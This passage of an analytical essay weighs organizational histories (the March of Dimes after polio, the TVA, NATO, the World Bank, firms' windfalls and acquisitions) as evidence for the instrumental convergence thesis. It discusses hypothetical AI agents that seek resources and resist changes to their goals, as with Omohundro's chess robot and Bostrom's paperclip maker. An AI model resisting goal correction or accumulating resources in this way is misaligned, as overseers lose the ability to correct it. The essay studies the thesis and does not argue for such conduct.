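Leaders who still wanted a revolution might have been just as cautious. The German government had outlawed the party's organizations from 1878 to 1890, so the party's leaders knew what the state could do to them if they defied it. Michels himself reports that even radical socialists saw organization as the only means of reaching their ends. Anyone who believed that would protect the party to reach those ends, just as Omohundro's chess robot would protect itself to keep playing chess. To tell the two motives apart, we would need a case where the leaders could have done a lot for socialism by putting the party at risk.

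Critics have also doubted how general the pattern is. In a 1910 letter described by Drochon, Michels's mentor Max Weber objected that power isn't always conservative, since the directors of industrial trusts had used theirs to revolutionary effect. Michels also knew the party best from Marburg, a small branch of craftsmen who tended to defer to educated men like him. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) still accepts that professional officials tend to dominate large parties. This supports Michels's account of who runs a party more than his claim about the goals they pursue.

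The American sociologist Robert Merton described a kind of goal displacement that can occur even when no one is trying to protect a job. In a 1940 essay reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957), he argued that it begins with an agency's need for reliable staff. The agency teaches officials to respect its rules and rewards them with promotion and a pension. It instills more respect than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer builds a bridge to bear more than its expected load. Officials then begin to value the rules for their own sake. When a case comes up that the rules' writers didn't foresee, the habits that usually make the agency efficient cause it to fail.

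Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau ruled that he had broken his residence by going on Byrd's expedition, although he had traveled on an American-flagged ship to a base on land the United States had some claim to.

Merton thought self-interest explained only part of this behavior and pride in a familiar way of working probably mattered more. Officials like these have no particular reason to want a larger agency. They may even fight new work, as did the Social Security staff who hated having to decide who was disabled.

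Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how an agency's allies changed its goals. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, produce electricity and develop one of the poorest regions in the country. The agency feared powerful local interests, so it let some of them share in its decisions, which Selznick called co-optation. It handed its farm program to the valley's agricultural colleges, which worked closely with the Farm Bureau, an organization dominated by better-off farmers. These partners gave the TVA political support, but they also shaped its policy. The TVA came to oppose another federal agency that helped poor tenant farmers, and it retreated from a plan to keep a wide strip of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

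On Selznick's account, the TVA is a mixed case because it gave up part of its mission to protect the rest, including its electricity program. An agent that cared most about electricity might well give up its farm policy to win allies, and the TVA did become the largest electric utility in the United States. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis, puts more weight on conflicts within the New Deal and on "ruthless domination", which makes the agency look less controlled by its neighbors.

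### A polio charity after polio

President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to lead the fight against the disease. It later took the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how the foundation raised tens of millions of dollars from small donors and built 3,100 local chapters. The foundation paid for patients' care and funded Jonas Salk, who began work on a vaccine in 1951.

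Basil O'Connor, the foundation's president, saw at once that a vaccine could leave it without a mission. He told a colleague, Melvin Glasser, that he felt like the head of General Motors learning that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete", and he asked Glasser to take charge of worrying about the future. In 1954, Gallup surveyed 2,000 members of the public for the foundation, and Columbia University researchers interviewed another 1,000 along with 234 chapter leaders. The results suggested that the foundation could probably take on other diseases if it kept its local chapters and middle-class volunteers.

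Glasser drew up 28 criteria for a new program. One essential criterion was that the problem should threaten people of every class and region, because the charity relied on small gifts. He found 16 neglected areas, including birth defects, alcoholism and juvenile delinquency. At a meeting in the Bahamas in November 1956, the leaders worried that geriatrics wouldn't interest the chapters and that mental illness would give volunteers too little to do. They liked arthritis and birth defects, which also disabled children and to which the foundation might apply its experience with viruses and rehabilitation.

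The Columbia sociologist David Sills studied the volunteers during these years. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* introduces his 1957 book, *The Volunteers*, with the question of what happens to people's devotion once the job is done. Sills expected the foundation to stay open and find new work, and in 1958 it did. Sociologists often use a separate term, goal succession, when an organization openly takes a new goal after achieving its old one, as the foundation did.

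In July 1958, O'Connor announced that the foundation would be a "flexible force" against disease. It would continue to work on polio and add arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the nervous system. Donations had begun to fall after the vaccine succeeded in 1955, and kept falling for about ten years. By 1959, chapters in half the states were insolvent and together owed hospitals about $7 million for treating polio patients. O'Connor stopped paying for such care in 1960, although he had promised to continue. In 1964, the foundation gave up arthritis to another charity, and once it concentrated on birth defects, donations rose again.

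The organization survived but became much smaller. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) reports that by the late 1960s its fundraising had fallen 75 percent in real terms from the 1954 peak. That peak was more than $64 million, or roughly $490 million at 2007 prices, twice the charity's revenue around 2007. By the mid-2010s, revenue was down to $169 million, and the charity was laying off staff and selling its headquarters. Its leaders clearly sought money, but it would be a poor example of an organization that accumulates resources.

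### When the sponsor changes the mission

The March of Dimes had no single sponsor, so its leaders could announce a new goal themselves and leave donors to accept or reject it. Most government-backed organizations don't have that freedom.

NATO lost its main opponent when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000), the political scientist Celeste Wallander attributes the alliance's survival to the kinds of assets it had built up. Some of an organization's assets are useful only for its original task, while others, such as a joint command and regular consultation, can help with many problems. Governments will adapt an organization that has enough of these general assets, because building a new one costs more. Suppose solving a new problem is worth $80 million to them. If a new alliance would cost $100 million and adapting the old one would cost $40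 million, they will keep an alliance that they would not have founded for this purpose, even if nobody on its staff cares whether it survives.

NATO's staff may have cared a great deal, but members' governments had to approve each new task. The pressure for new tasks also came partly from politicians such as the American senator Richard Lugar, who argued in 1993 that NATO had to go "out of area or out of business". It fought in Bosnia and Kosovo that decade while the number of American troops in Europe fell from about 300,000 to about 100,000, so here too NATO took on more tasks with fewer resources.

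The World Bank, which 44 governments designed in 1944 to finance reconstruction and development, is more often accused of mission creep. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, argued in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (2001) that its aims had multiplied until no management could handle them all. Some of the new work originated inside the Bank. In 1996 its president, James Wolfensohn, took up the fight against corruption, which its staff had avoided because the charter limited them to economic matters. Other work came from the governments that own the Bank. In 1989, for instance, the US Congress told the American representative on its board not to support environmentally risky projects unless an assessment had been available for 120 days.

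The recent dispute over climate policy shows how quickly a sponsor's demands can change. In October 2022, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen called on the Bank to do more about global problems, including climate change. A year later the Bank added "a livable planet" to its mission statement. In April 2025, her successor, Scott Bessent, accused both the Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial crisis, of mission creep. He complained that the Fund spent too much time on climate, gender and social issues, and wanted the Bank to finance a wider range of energy projects. In June 2025, the Bank's board agreed to end its longstanding refusal to finance nuclear power. By the start of 2026, Bessent's former chief of staff, Dan Katz, was second-in-command at the Fund.

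So the same department asked for a broader mission and then, less than three years later, objected to how broad it was. Both times, the Bank moved at least part of the way toward its largest shareholder's position. This looks more like obedience than expansion, although many of the Bank's staff probably welcomed the first request more than the second. A list of the Bank's activities over the years would make the climate work look like mission creep without showing who asked for it. Better evidence would include who first proposed a task, who argued against it, and whether officials tried to continue it after the sponsor lost interest.

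### Organizations that closed

Some organizations do close when their work is finished. Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to sell the assets of failed savings institutions, and it closed at the end of 1995, a year earlier than the original law required. But Congress had set the date, so we can't tell from the closure whether the corporation's officials would have preferred to stay.

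Freedom to Marry is better evidence because its own leaders decided to close it. Evan Wolfson founded this American campaign group in 2003 to win marriage rights for same-sex couples. The Supreme Court recognized those rights nationwide in June 2015, and the group shut down early in 2016. It could have used its donors, experienced staff and famous victory to raise money for another cause, much as O'Connor did.

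The closure shows that an organization's leaders can treat it as a means to a goal and close it when the goal is met. This fits the idea of a fixed final goal fairly well, because an agent that values an organization only for what it achieves has much less reason to keep it once that work is done. But one case isn't enough to judge how common such decisions are, and the counts of American agencies that ended don't help much, since politicians closed many of them for other reasons.

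The case isn't a perfect fit, because a later court could reverse the ruling. An agent like Bostrom's paperclip maker would have stayed to guard against that, whereas Wolfson and his donors had many other things to do.

### The argument from changed goals

These histories complicate the use of organizations as evidence that AI agents with narrow goals will seek resources. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent keeps its final goal and resists attempts to change it, because a future self with a different goal would no longer work toward the present one. In goal displacement, by contrast, an organization's goal changes while the organization survives.

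An agent that had the foundation's resources in 1958 and cared only about preventing polio would judge every plan by the number of cases prevented. It would count moving $10 million to arthritis as a loss if the money could prevent even one case of polio anywhere. According to Time, US cases fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 1,000 by 1962, but the disease remained common in much of the world. In 1988, when the World Health Organization and its partners began a global eradication campaign, polio was still paralyzing an estimated 350,000 people a year. The agent would have taken its money and virus laboratories abroad. O'Connor's foundation kept funding better polio vaccines for a time, but it mostly looked for other diseases to fight in America.

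Some changes of goal weaken the comparison more than others. An agent has the most reason to resist a change of goal when much of its current goal remains to be achieved, and very little when nothing more can be done toward it. It also matters whether the organization itself or an outside sponsor changed the goal.

| Case | Was the old goal finished? | Who pressed for the change? |
|---|---|---|
| German Social Democrats | No | The party's leaders, in Michels's account |
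| TVA farm program | No | Local farm interests, with the TVA's consent |
| March of Dimes | Nearly, in the United States | The charity's leaders |
| NATO in the 1990s | It seemed so | Largely member governments |
| World Bank on climate | No | Shareholder governments, among others |

The Social Democrats and the TVA should be the strongest cases against the thesis, since the people in charge neglected a goal they had not yet achieved. But they are also the two cases in which protecting the organization could have been a means to the original goal, or to another part of it. The Bank's case is weak evidence either way, because an agent can resist a change of goal and still be overruled by its owners.

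The March of Dimes did meet some resistance from its chapters and volunteers. Many chapters still thought of themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation". When O'Connor cut off payments for polio patients and merged chapters to save money, more volunteers left than the leaders had expected. These volunteers seem to have thought the organization was worth their time only while it fought polio. The prediction of a fixed goal therefore describes them better than it describes the foundation. However, an agent with a single set of goals has no members who could leave over a change.

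Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its goals so that others will trust it or cooperate with it. A charity that depends on small gifts has an obvious reason to care about what its donors like. But Bostrom's agent accepts the new goal because doing so helps it achieve the old one, and it is hard to see how research on arthritis would have helped prevent polio.

### Was survival the real goal?

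One reply is that the foundation's leaders always had the same goal, which was to keep it going. On this view, polio served that goal for twenty years, and they replaced it when it no longer did. This fits Michels's view of organizations. It also explains why the leaders asked what would appeal to donors and volunteers before choosing another disease.

The foundation's actions before 1955 are much harder to explain this way. O'Connor knew from 1951 that a vaccine would destroy his charity's purpose, and he funded its development anyway. In 1954, Glasser, whose job was to consider the foundation's future, slowed that work for 18 months to help direct the national trial of the vaccine. People who cared only about the foundation's survival would have had good reason to delay the trial. They couldn't have delayed it forever, since donors might have lost patience or another body might have funded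 Salk, but nothing in the record suggests that O'Connor or Glasser tried to delay it. O'Connor also gave away the arthritis program in 1964, when he thought another charity could run it properly.

It seems more likely that the leaders wanted to beat polio and also thought it would be a waste to break up an organization with so much skill and public support. O'Connor said that closing it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people". He had an interest in believing this, but he may have been sincere.

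Even if the reply is correct, it contradicts the first step of the argument from organizations, which is that the organization has a narrow goal. An organization whose members want it to survive, whatever it does, will look for money, but that would not be evidence about an agent that wants only to prevent polio or win at chess.

In a more careful version of the reply, survival began as a means and became a goal in its own right, as obedience to rules does in Merton's account. This may be true of many organizations, but instrumental convergence makes a different prediction, that an agent will drop a means once it stops helping. Evidence that an organization came to value survival for its own sake can't show that it would have given survival up when it no longer served the original goal.

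### Was the mission always broader?

The other reply is that the mission was worded too narrowly from the start. On this view, the foundation's real purpose was to protect children from disabling disease, or to use volunteers and research against disease wherever they were most needed. Polio came first because people feared it most. The later work then served the same goal, and keeping the organization was a sensible way to pursue it.

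This has some merit. The foundation had paid for broad research on viruses and cell biology well before 1955, and its leaders preferred diseases similar to polio. But Glasser's list also included alcoholism and juvenile delinquency, which have little in common with polio or with each other. Many donors also acted as though they had given money to end polio and that job was finished.

Organizations can also easily make a mission look consistent in hindsight. In its own history, March of Dimes describes the mission O'Connor announced in 1958 as preventing birth defects. Baghdady and Maddock show that he announced a list of diseases, and that birth defects became the single focus only after the broader program failed to attract donors. Someone who read only the charity's version would see a fairly direct path from polio to birth defects to premature babies. To avoid this mistake, we should look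 for the broader mission in what people wrote and paid for before they had a reason to change.

NATO passes that test better. Its founding treaty of 1949 commits members to defend one another against an armed attack from anyone, and doesn't name the Soviet Union. Governments that kept the alliance through the 1990s could reasonably say they wanted protection against threats they couldn't yet identify. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO again prepared to defend Europe against Moscow, using much of the structure it had kept. In this case, maintaining an organization without a clear enemy did serve the original goal.

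The World Bank's expansion into new areas is compatible with a fixed goal. Its charter has named development as a purpose since 1944, and schools, courts, clean air and honest officials can all contribute to development. But a goal this broad can justify nearly any new program, so the Bank's expansion isn't evidence about whether narrow goals lead to resource-seeking.

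## Separating managers' interests from the firm's goal

Firms have a much narrower goal than the World Bank. Economists usually assume that a firm exists to make money for its owners, a goal that no amount of profit completes. If narrow, open-ended goals make organizations seek resources endlessly, we should see this in firms.

Growth that serves the goal and growth that serves the people in charge are also easier to tell apart in firms. Nobody can say exactly how large a welfare department should be, but a firm's managers can estimate the point where further growth would make the owners poorer. If the firm keeps growing past that point, either the managers have made a mistake or someone other than the owners benefits.

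### When a profit-seeking firm should stop

A firm's cost of capital is the return its owners could get elsewhere at similar risk. Managers acting for the owners should fund the best investments first, continue until the return on the last dollar falls to the cost of capital, and pay out whatever cash is left.

Suppose a delivery firm with a 10 percent cost of capital is buying warehouses. Each warehouse adds $2 million a year to the firm's profit indefinitely, so it is worth $20 million. The first costs $11 million, and each further one costs $1 million more because the remaining sellers want higher prices. The first warehouse returns 18 percent a year and the tenth, at $20 million, returns 10 percent. The eleventh would return less than the owners could earn elsewhere, so the firm should stop at ten.

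| Warehouses | Total price ($ million) | Worth to owners ($ million) | Owners' gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 100 | 35 |
| 10 | 155 | 200 | 45 |
| 15 | 270 | 300 | 30 |
| 19 | 380 | 380 | 0 |

If the firm had $380 million in cash, it should spend $155 million and return the other $225 million to its owners.

The twentieth warehouse would be as useful as the first, and the owners would always like more profit. The firm stops only because warehouses get more expensive. If they all cost $11 million, the same goal would lead it to keep buying as long as any were for sale. If the cost of capital fell to 5 percent, each warehouse would be worth $40 million and the firm should buy thirty. An unlimited goal can therefore lead to limited acquisition, but the limit depends on costs and changes with them. Bostrom's paperclip maker is the opposite case, because it has a limited goal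 but gives up almost nothing by acquiring more.

Money is also an unusual resource for a firm, because it is both a means and the goal. A firm that pays cash to its owners is delivering profit, much as the chess robot would be winning games, rather than refusing a resource as the FBI did with drug cases. Payouts are common. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* reports that firms that have reached the stage of distributing cash dominate the public stock markets by value and earnings. The useful question is therefore what managers do with money once they run out of good investments.

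### Why managers might keep going

Managers of large firms usually own very little of them. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, cite a sample of large American public firms in which 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of the company. A chief executive who owns 2 percent bears two cents of every dollar the firm wastes, and may benefit personally from the waste. For example, managers may benefit from empire-building, which means expanding a firm beyond the size that serves its owners.

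The economist William Baumol proposed in 1959 that managers maximize sales as long as profits are high enough to satisfy the owners. If the delivery firm's owners required only that it not lose money, its managers would buy nineteen warehouses instead of ten. Niskanen's budget-maximizing officials expanded their bridge agency in the same way, until its budget just covered its costs.

Robin Marris argued in 1964 that managers want their firms to grow but have to worry about takeovers. Growth that costs the owners too much lowers the share price, and a low share price attracts a buyer who may replace the managers. If Marris is right, managers grow the firm as fast as they safely can, and will grow it faster when they are protected from takeovers.

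Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defined free cash flow as the money left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. For the delivery firm, this is the $225 million. It resembles the discretionary surplus in an agency. Jensen expected managers to keep this money, because paying it out leaves them with less to control and may force them to ask for more later from investors, who would then examine their plans. Growth also tends to raise managers' pay and create senior posts for their subordinates. The federal employees Johnson and Libecap studied gained much less from their agencies' growth.

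Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which brought in enormous amounts of cash. People then used less oil and the industry needed to shrink, but its managers kept drilling. One analyst found that 30 large oil firms earned less than 10 percent before tax on exploration and development from 1982 to 1984. Managers also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired a retailer, and Exxon went into office equipment.

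Investors had doubts about these decisions at the time. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration, whereas other industrial firms' share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment. Still, the decisions are easier to call wasteful now that we know what happened to oil prices, and Jensen acknowledged that some of the acquisitions failed partly through bad luck.

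Jensen recommended debt as a remedy. Managers can cut a dividend, but if they miss an interest payment, the lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on conflicts between managers and owners the cornerstone of modern corporate finance.

### What firms did with unexpected money

High profits usually come with good opportunities, so a firm that earns more and then expands may be doing what its owners want. A cleaner test would look at firms that receive cash without gaining new opportunities to invest it. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for such firms among those involved in lawsuits. They started with 110 companies that had won or lost awards in the early and mid-1980s and kept 11 winners whose awards were large but largely or entirely unrelated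 to their current business. Several had sued over products they no longer made. The median award, after taxes and legal fees, equaled 22 percent of the firm's assets.

These firms had few good uses for the money. The median firm's market value was about half the book value of its assets, which suggests that investors expected poor returns from anything it did. Managers acting in the owners' interest would have closed the worst operations and paid out the rest.

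The managers did close some operations, but over the next few years the median firm spent slightly more than its entire award on buying other businesses. The median increase in dividends was zero, and most firms borrowed more. DASA, a former maker of telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business, and it got rid of two of its three new businesses within two years. At the median firm, the top three executives received extra cash pay equal to 16 percent of the award. By one of the economists' measures, the median firm was worth $31 million less after three years than if it had earned 10 percent on the money it put into research, equipment and acquisitions.

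Some firms bought back shares, but mostly from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers. Berkey Photo, for example, paid more than the market price for the 16 percent stake of its largest shareholder, which three months earlier had planned to raise that stake to 45 percent. Blanchard and his coauthors concluded that managers wanted their firms to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge.

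Survival was a poor means to the firm's own goal, even though the behavior resembles instrumental convergence. Many of these owners would probably have done better if the firm had shut down sooner and given them the money. The managers needed the firm to survive because they wanted to keep running it. The study therefore supports the claim that people seek resources as a means to their own ends, but counts against the claim that the firm's goal produced the behavior.

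Three of the firms made no significant acquisitions after their awards, and all three merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that holding cash attracts buyers, so managers who would rather not waste money may have to waste it to keep their firms independent. Selection would then explain part of the pattern, because the firms that stayed independent would be the ones that spent their cash, whatever their managers wanted. Three firms are too few to establish this, and the economists say that even their full sample is too small for definitive conclusions.

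A much larger windfall had a different result. A 2017 tax law gave American multinationals immediate access to at least $1.7 trillion in profits they had kept abroad to avoid tax. In *The Real and Financial Effects of Internal Liquidity*, Albertus, Glover and Levine used confidential government data and found no evidence that companies increased their investment, wages, research or acquisitions in the United States. For every dollar the law freed, companies paid out about 30 cents to shareholders over the next two years and kept about 48 cents. Companies with less concentrated institutional ownership, which the economists used as a sign of weaker oversight, kept no more than the others.

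The Congressional Research Service reviewed research on the tax law in *Economic Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* and found no substantial problems with the study's methods. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms* (2021, revised February 2026), Furno also finds that the law led to large payouts and only a modest economic stimulus. His result is harder to interpret as a test of what firms do with a windfall, because the law also changed how profitable new investments would be.

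The multinationals' managers don't look like empire-builders, but they kept almost half the money, so they didn't simply follow the stopping rule either. They may have wanted protection against a bad year, which would serve the owners too. Albertus and colleagues also point out that the law made it cheaper to hold cash inside a firm, so the owners may have lost very little. Many of these companies could already borrow easily, so a manager who wanted an empire didn't have to wait for the tax law. The lack of a spending spree is therefore weaker evidence of what managers wanted than it first appears.

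### Managers with less to fear

Marris's account predicts that managers will expand their firms when takeovers become harder. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that obstructed hostile takeovers, typically by making a buyer wait several years before merging with the firm or selling its assets. Bertrand and Mullainathan used these laws to study what managers do when the threat of a takeover is weaker.

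Bertrand and Mullainathan's design relies on each law covering firms incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Take two plants in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by a firm incorporated in California. They share a local economy, but when Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first firm's managers gained protection. The study makes comparisons like this using about 224,000 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

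Protected firms closed or sold fewer plants. In an average year, about 9 percent of plants left their firm, and the laws reduced that by around 2 percentage points. Protected firms also built or bought fewer plants, by a similar amount, and their overall size didn't change. Wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and 4 percent for white-collar staff, while productivity and the return on capital fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers a "quiet life" to building an empire. Closing a plant may mean a fight with a union, and opening one requires finding a project and perhaps learning a new industry.

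The one exception was employment in head offices and other administrative offices, which rose by roughly a tenth although the firms weren't producing more. Parkinson described a similar pattern at the Admiralty.

Later researchers have questioned whether the laws protected anyone. By the mid-1980s, a firm could already defend itself with a "poison pill", a plan that makes a takeover prohibitively expensive by letting every shareholder except the hostile buyer receive extra shares. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, applied newer statistical methods to this kind of study and found little evidence that the laws had a consistent effect. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, were less dismissive of the laws, but found that the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially after accounting for firms'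 other defenses and for court rulings.

The data also contained errors. *The Law and Finance*, a legal critique of this research, reports that Bertrand and Mullainathan classified 331 firms as being in states without antitakeover laws, but 152 of them were in states that had passed a takeover law or a law approving poison pills. The misclassified firms were unusually small, which could distort the comparison.

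If the laws changed very little, the quiet-life study doesn't show what managers do when they feel safe. That removes a test the empire-building theory had seemed to fail, but it isn't evidence for the theory. There is some separate evidence that managers are cautious. Gong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns*, found that acquisitions by firms with powerful chief executives have less extreme results, especially at the successful end. They argue that a failed deal hurts a chief executive's career more than a successful one helps it, so those with the power to choose will avoid risk. But a chief executive who avoids risky deals might still want a larger firm.

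### Acquisitions that cost the owners money

The quickest way for managers to make their firm larger is to buy another company. Economists usually judge an acquisition by how the buyer's share price changes when it announces the deal. In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005) found that buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion when deals were announced from 1998 through 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions, compared with $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar, in all of the 1980s.

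A few deals by firms with extremely high share prices caused most of the later loss. Without those deals, the buyers' shareholders would have gained. The same economists found in *Do shareholders of acquiring firms gain from acquisitions?* (2003) that shareholders of small buyers gained $8 billion while those of large buyers lost $226 billion. A falling share price is an imperfect measure of a bad deal. When a firm pays with its own shares, investors may suspect that its managers think the shares are overpriced, and the price can drop for that reason alone.

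A manager may make a bad acquisition out of overconfidence rather than a desire to build an empire, as Malmendier and Tate suggest in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*. As a sign of overconfidence, they looked for chief executives who kept options on their own company's shares until the options expired, although most of their wealth already depended on the company. These executives made more acquisitions, especially in unrelated industries, and the effect was largest at firms with plenty of cash. An overconfident manager may be trying to make the owners richer but misjudging the deal. Overconfidence and empire-building both predict more bad deals where there is more cash, so that pattern can't be used to distinguish between them.

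Bonuses provide better evidence about managers' motives. More than a third of American firms pay some executives for reaching targets such as sales or market share, and most of these firms count sales gained by buying another company. Bakke, Kronlund and colleagues (2023) found in *Growth-promoting Bonuses and Mergers and Acquisitions* that executives with these bonuses were more likely to make acquisitions. Their summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, covers 1,200 large firms and 5,000 deals from 2007 to 2017. The buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.21 percent when its executives had growth bonuses and rose by 0.64 percent when they didn't. Executives gained about $200,000 in bonuses from the acquisitions and lost about $18,000 on their own shares.

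Exchange rates allowed a sharper test. When the dollar weakens, an American exporter's foreign sales are worth more in dollars, so its executives can reach a sales target without buying other companies. Exporters with growth bonuses then made relatively fewer acquisitions. Executives who wanted a large firm for its own sake would have had no reason to buy less when the target became easier to reach. These executives seem to have treated growth as a means to a bonus. Their boards had chosen the target, so part of this "empire-building" was a response to instructions.

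Chicago Booth's *Building an Empire* describes research by Avery, Chevalier and Schaefer, who found that managers who made acquisitions gained more in standing, such as seats on other companies' boards, than in pay. *Activism and empire building* reports that after activist hedge funds intervened as shareholders, firms made fewer acquisitions and earned much better returns on them. The funds achieved this partly by removing chief executives and changing how firms paid them. These findings suggest that the firms' profit goal hadn't required all of the earlier acquisitions.

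### Taking control of suppliers

A firm can also have good reasons to acquire things it doesn't need for immediate profit. *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, explains much of what organizations do by their need for things that others control, an account known as resource dependence theory. A firm depends most on a supplier when the supply is vital, few others can provide it, and the supplier decides who gets it. Managers can make the supply more certain by buying the supplier, starting a joint venture with it, or inviting its executives onto their board. They can also expand into other businesses so that the firm depends less on any single relationship.

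This is the theory of organizations closest to instrumental convergence. Firms that make cars, medicines and newspapers have little in common, but all benefit from secure supplies, and each could want to control a supplier for the sake of its own product.

A firm's goal justifies buying control only up to a certain price. Suppose a carmaker buys its brakes from one company, and each year there is a 10 percent chance of a dispute that would cost the carmaker $30 million. Avoiding that expected loss of $3 million a year is worth $30 million at a 10 percent cost of capital. If the brake company is worth $100 million to anyone else and owning it would prevent every dispute, the carmaker should pay up to $130 million for it. If a second supplier could remove the same risk for $1 million a year, the carmaker should pay no more than $110 million. Managers who pay $150 million are paying more than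 the firm's goal justifies in either case.

There is modest evidence for the theory. In 1972, Pfeffer found that American industries that traded more with each other also had more mergers between them. Sydney Finkelstein repeated the study in 1997 with more detailed data and found a much weaker relationship. In 2005, Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski studied mergers between American public companies from 1985 to 2000. They found that mergers were more common when two industries depended heavily on each other, but less common when one depended much more on the other. The firm that most needs control often cannot get it, because the stronger firm has little reason to agree to a merger.

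Trading partners may merge for other reasons, such as saving on transport or knowing each other's business well. Resource dependence theory can also explain almost any acquisition. DASA's oil wells made it less dependent on the telephone industry, so they fit the theory as easily as the view that its managers were protecting their jobs. Pfeffer and Salancik also start from an organization's need to survive, and managers who want to keep their jobs need it to survive too.

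A firm run by its owners avoids this last problem. The Ford family owned all of the Ford Motor Company in the 1920s, when Britain restricted rubber exports from its Asian colonies. Henry Ford responded by acquiring a huge tract of the Brazilian Amazon to grow rubber for his own tires, and in 1928 his company began building a town there called Fordlândia. Ford wanted the land because cars need tires, not because a manager was building an empire at the owners' expense. He also had aims unrelated to making cars, since he banned alcohol in the town and encouraged square dancing. Leaf blight ruined the trees, and by 1945 synthetic rubber had made the plantations much less important. The company then sold them to the Brazilian government at a loss of roughly $20 million, giving up a resource that no longer served its purpose.

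## Deciding which explanation fits a case

Henry Ford's reason for buying land in the Amazon is fairly clear, but most growth has several possible causes. After allowing for prices, demand, labor costs and budget rules, we have four possible explanations for the remaining growth. Officials may have sought resources for the sake of the mission, or for private ends such as pay, security or a more interesting job. The sponsor may have assigned new tasks. Or selection may have favored organizations that tend to grow.

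### What each explanation predicts

Selection is the hardest of these explanations to picture, because it can produce a pattern that nobody wanted. Suppose a government has 100 agencies, and half of them habitually ask for more money every year. In each decade, 10 percent of the agencies with the habit close, compared with 30 percent of the others. After three decades, about 36 agencies with the habit and 17 without it remain, so the share with the habit has risen from 50 to 68 percent even though no agency changed its behavior. The officials who ask for more may simply be filling in the budget form the way their predecessors did.

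Selection can explain why a habit is common but not how it began, and it works only if the habit affects survival. The three firms that made no significant acquisitions after their lawsuit awards later merged with other companies, which hints at such an effect. In Lewis's data on American agencies, however, the risk of closure depended partly on which party held the presidency, which has little to do with how much money an agency seeks.

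| Explanation | Who proposes the growth? | What does the organization acquire? | Does it stop when the mission is met? | What if officials gain nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources sought for the mission | Officials, with some estimate of what the mission needs | Money and powers with many uses, plus tools for the task | Yes, unless more resources cost almost nothing | They still seek the resources |
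| Officials' private ends | Officials or their union | Money they can spend freely, senior posts, better pay | No | They lose interest |
| Tasks assigned by the sponsor | Legislators, ministers or a president | Mostly money tied to the task | Only when the sponsor loses interest | Growth continues, even if officials object |
| Selection | Officials, out of habit | Whatever helped earlier organizations survive | No | The habit continues |

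Knowing who proposed the growth can show whether the sponsor or the officials drove it, but not whether the officials cared about the mission or about themselves. We need the last two columns for that. A director about to retire might press for an expansion that will arrive after she leaves, or officials might argue for new posts in another agency. Such cases are rare but worth looking for, because the officials have little to gain personally.

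The type of resource the organization acquired is a weaker clue. Instrumental convergence predicts that organizations will seek resources with many uses, but a narrow mission can also require something very specific, as when a carmaker buys a brake company to secure its supplies.

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the mission as people described it before the growth began.
2. Divide the history into episodes, since a budget may rise for one reason in the 1990s and another in the 2020s.
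3. For each episode, find the earliest proposal and what officials had asked for by then.
4. Check what the new money could pay for, and who benefited personally.
5. Look for moments when the explanations disagree, such as a year when the mission became easier or the sponsor lost interest.

### How little growth shows by itself

Bayes' rule tells us how far an observation should change our minds. To compare the mission explanation with the sponsor explanation, we use

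new odds = old odds × P(observation if mission) ÷ P(observation if sponsor).

Suppose an agency has grown, and we initially think it equally likely that its officials sought resources for the mission or that its sponsor kept assigning it tasks. Suppose also that growth is 90 percent likely under the first explanation and 80 percent likely under the second. Learning of the growth multiplies the odds of the mission explanation by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises its probability from 50 to about 53 percent. The change is small because both explanations make growth likely.

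Suppose the archives show that the sponsor proposed the growth before any official asked for it. This might be 15 percent likely if officials were seeking resources for the mission and 60 percent likely if the sponsor was responsible. The ratio is 0.25, which lowers the odds of the mission explanation from 1.125 to 0.28, or a probability of 22 percent. We would need about twelve independent pieces of evidence as weak as growth to move the odds equally far in the other direction. Twelve years of growth in a single agency wouldn't count as twelve, because each year's budget starts from the previous year's.

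A third explanation can change the result. The percentages below are again invented, and they assume that one explanation was the main cause.

| Observation | If mission | If private ends | If sponsor |
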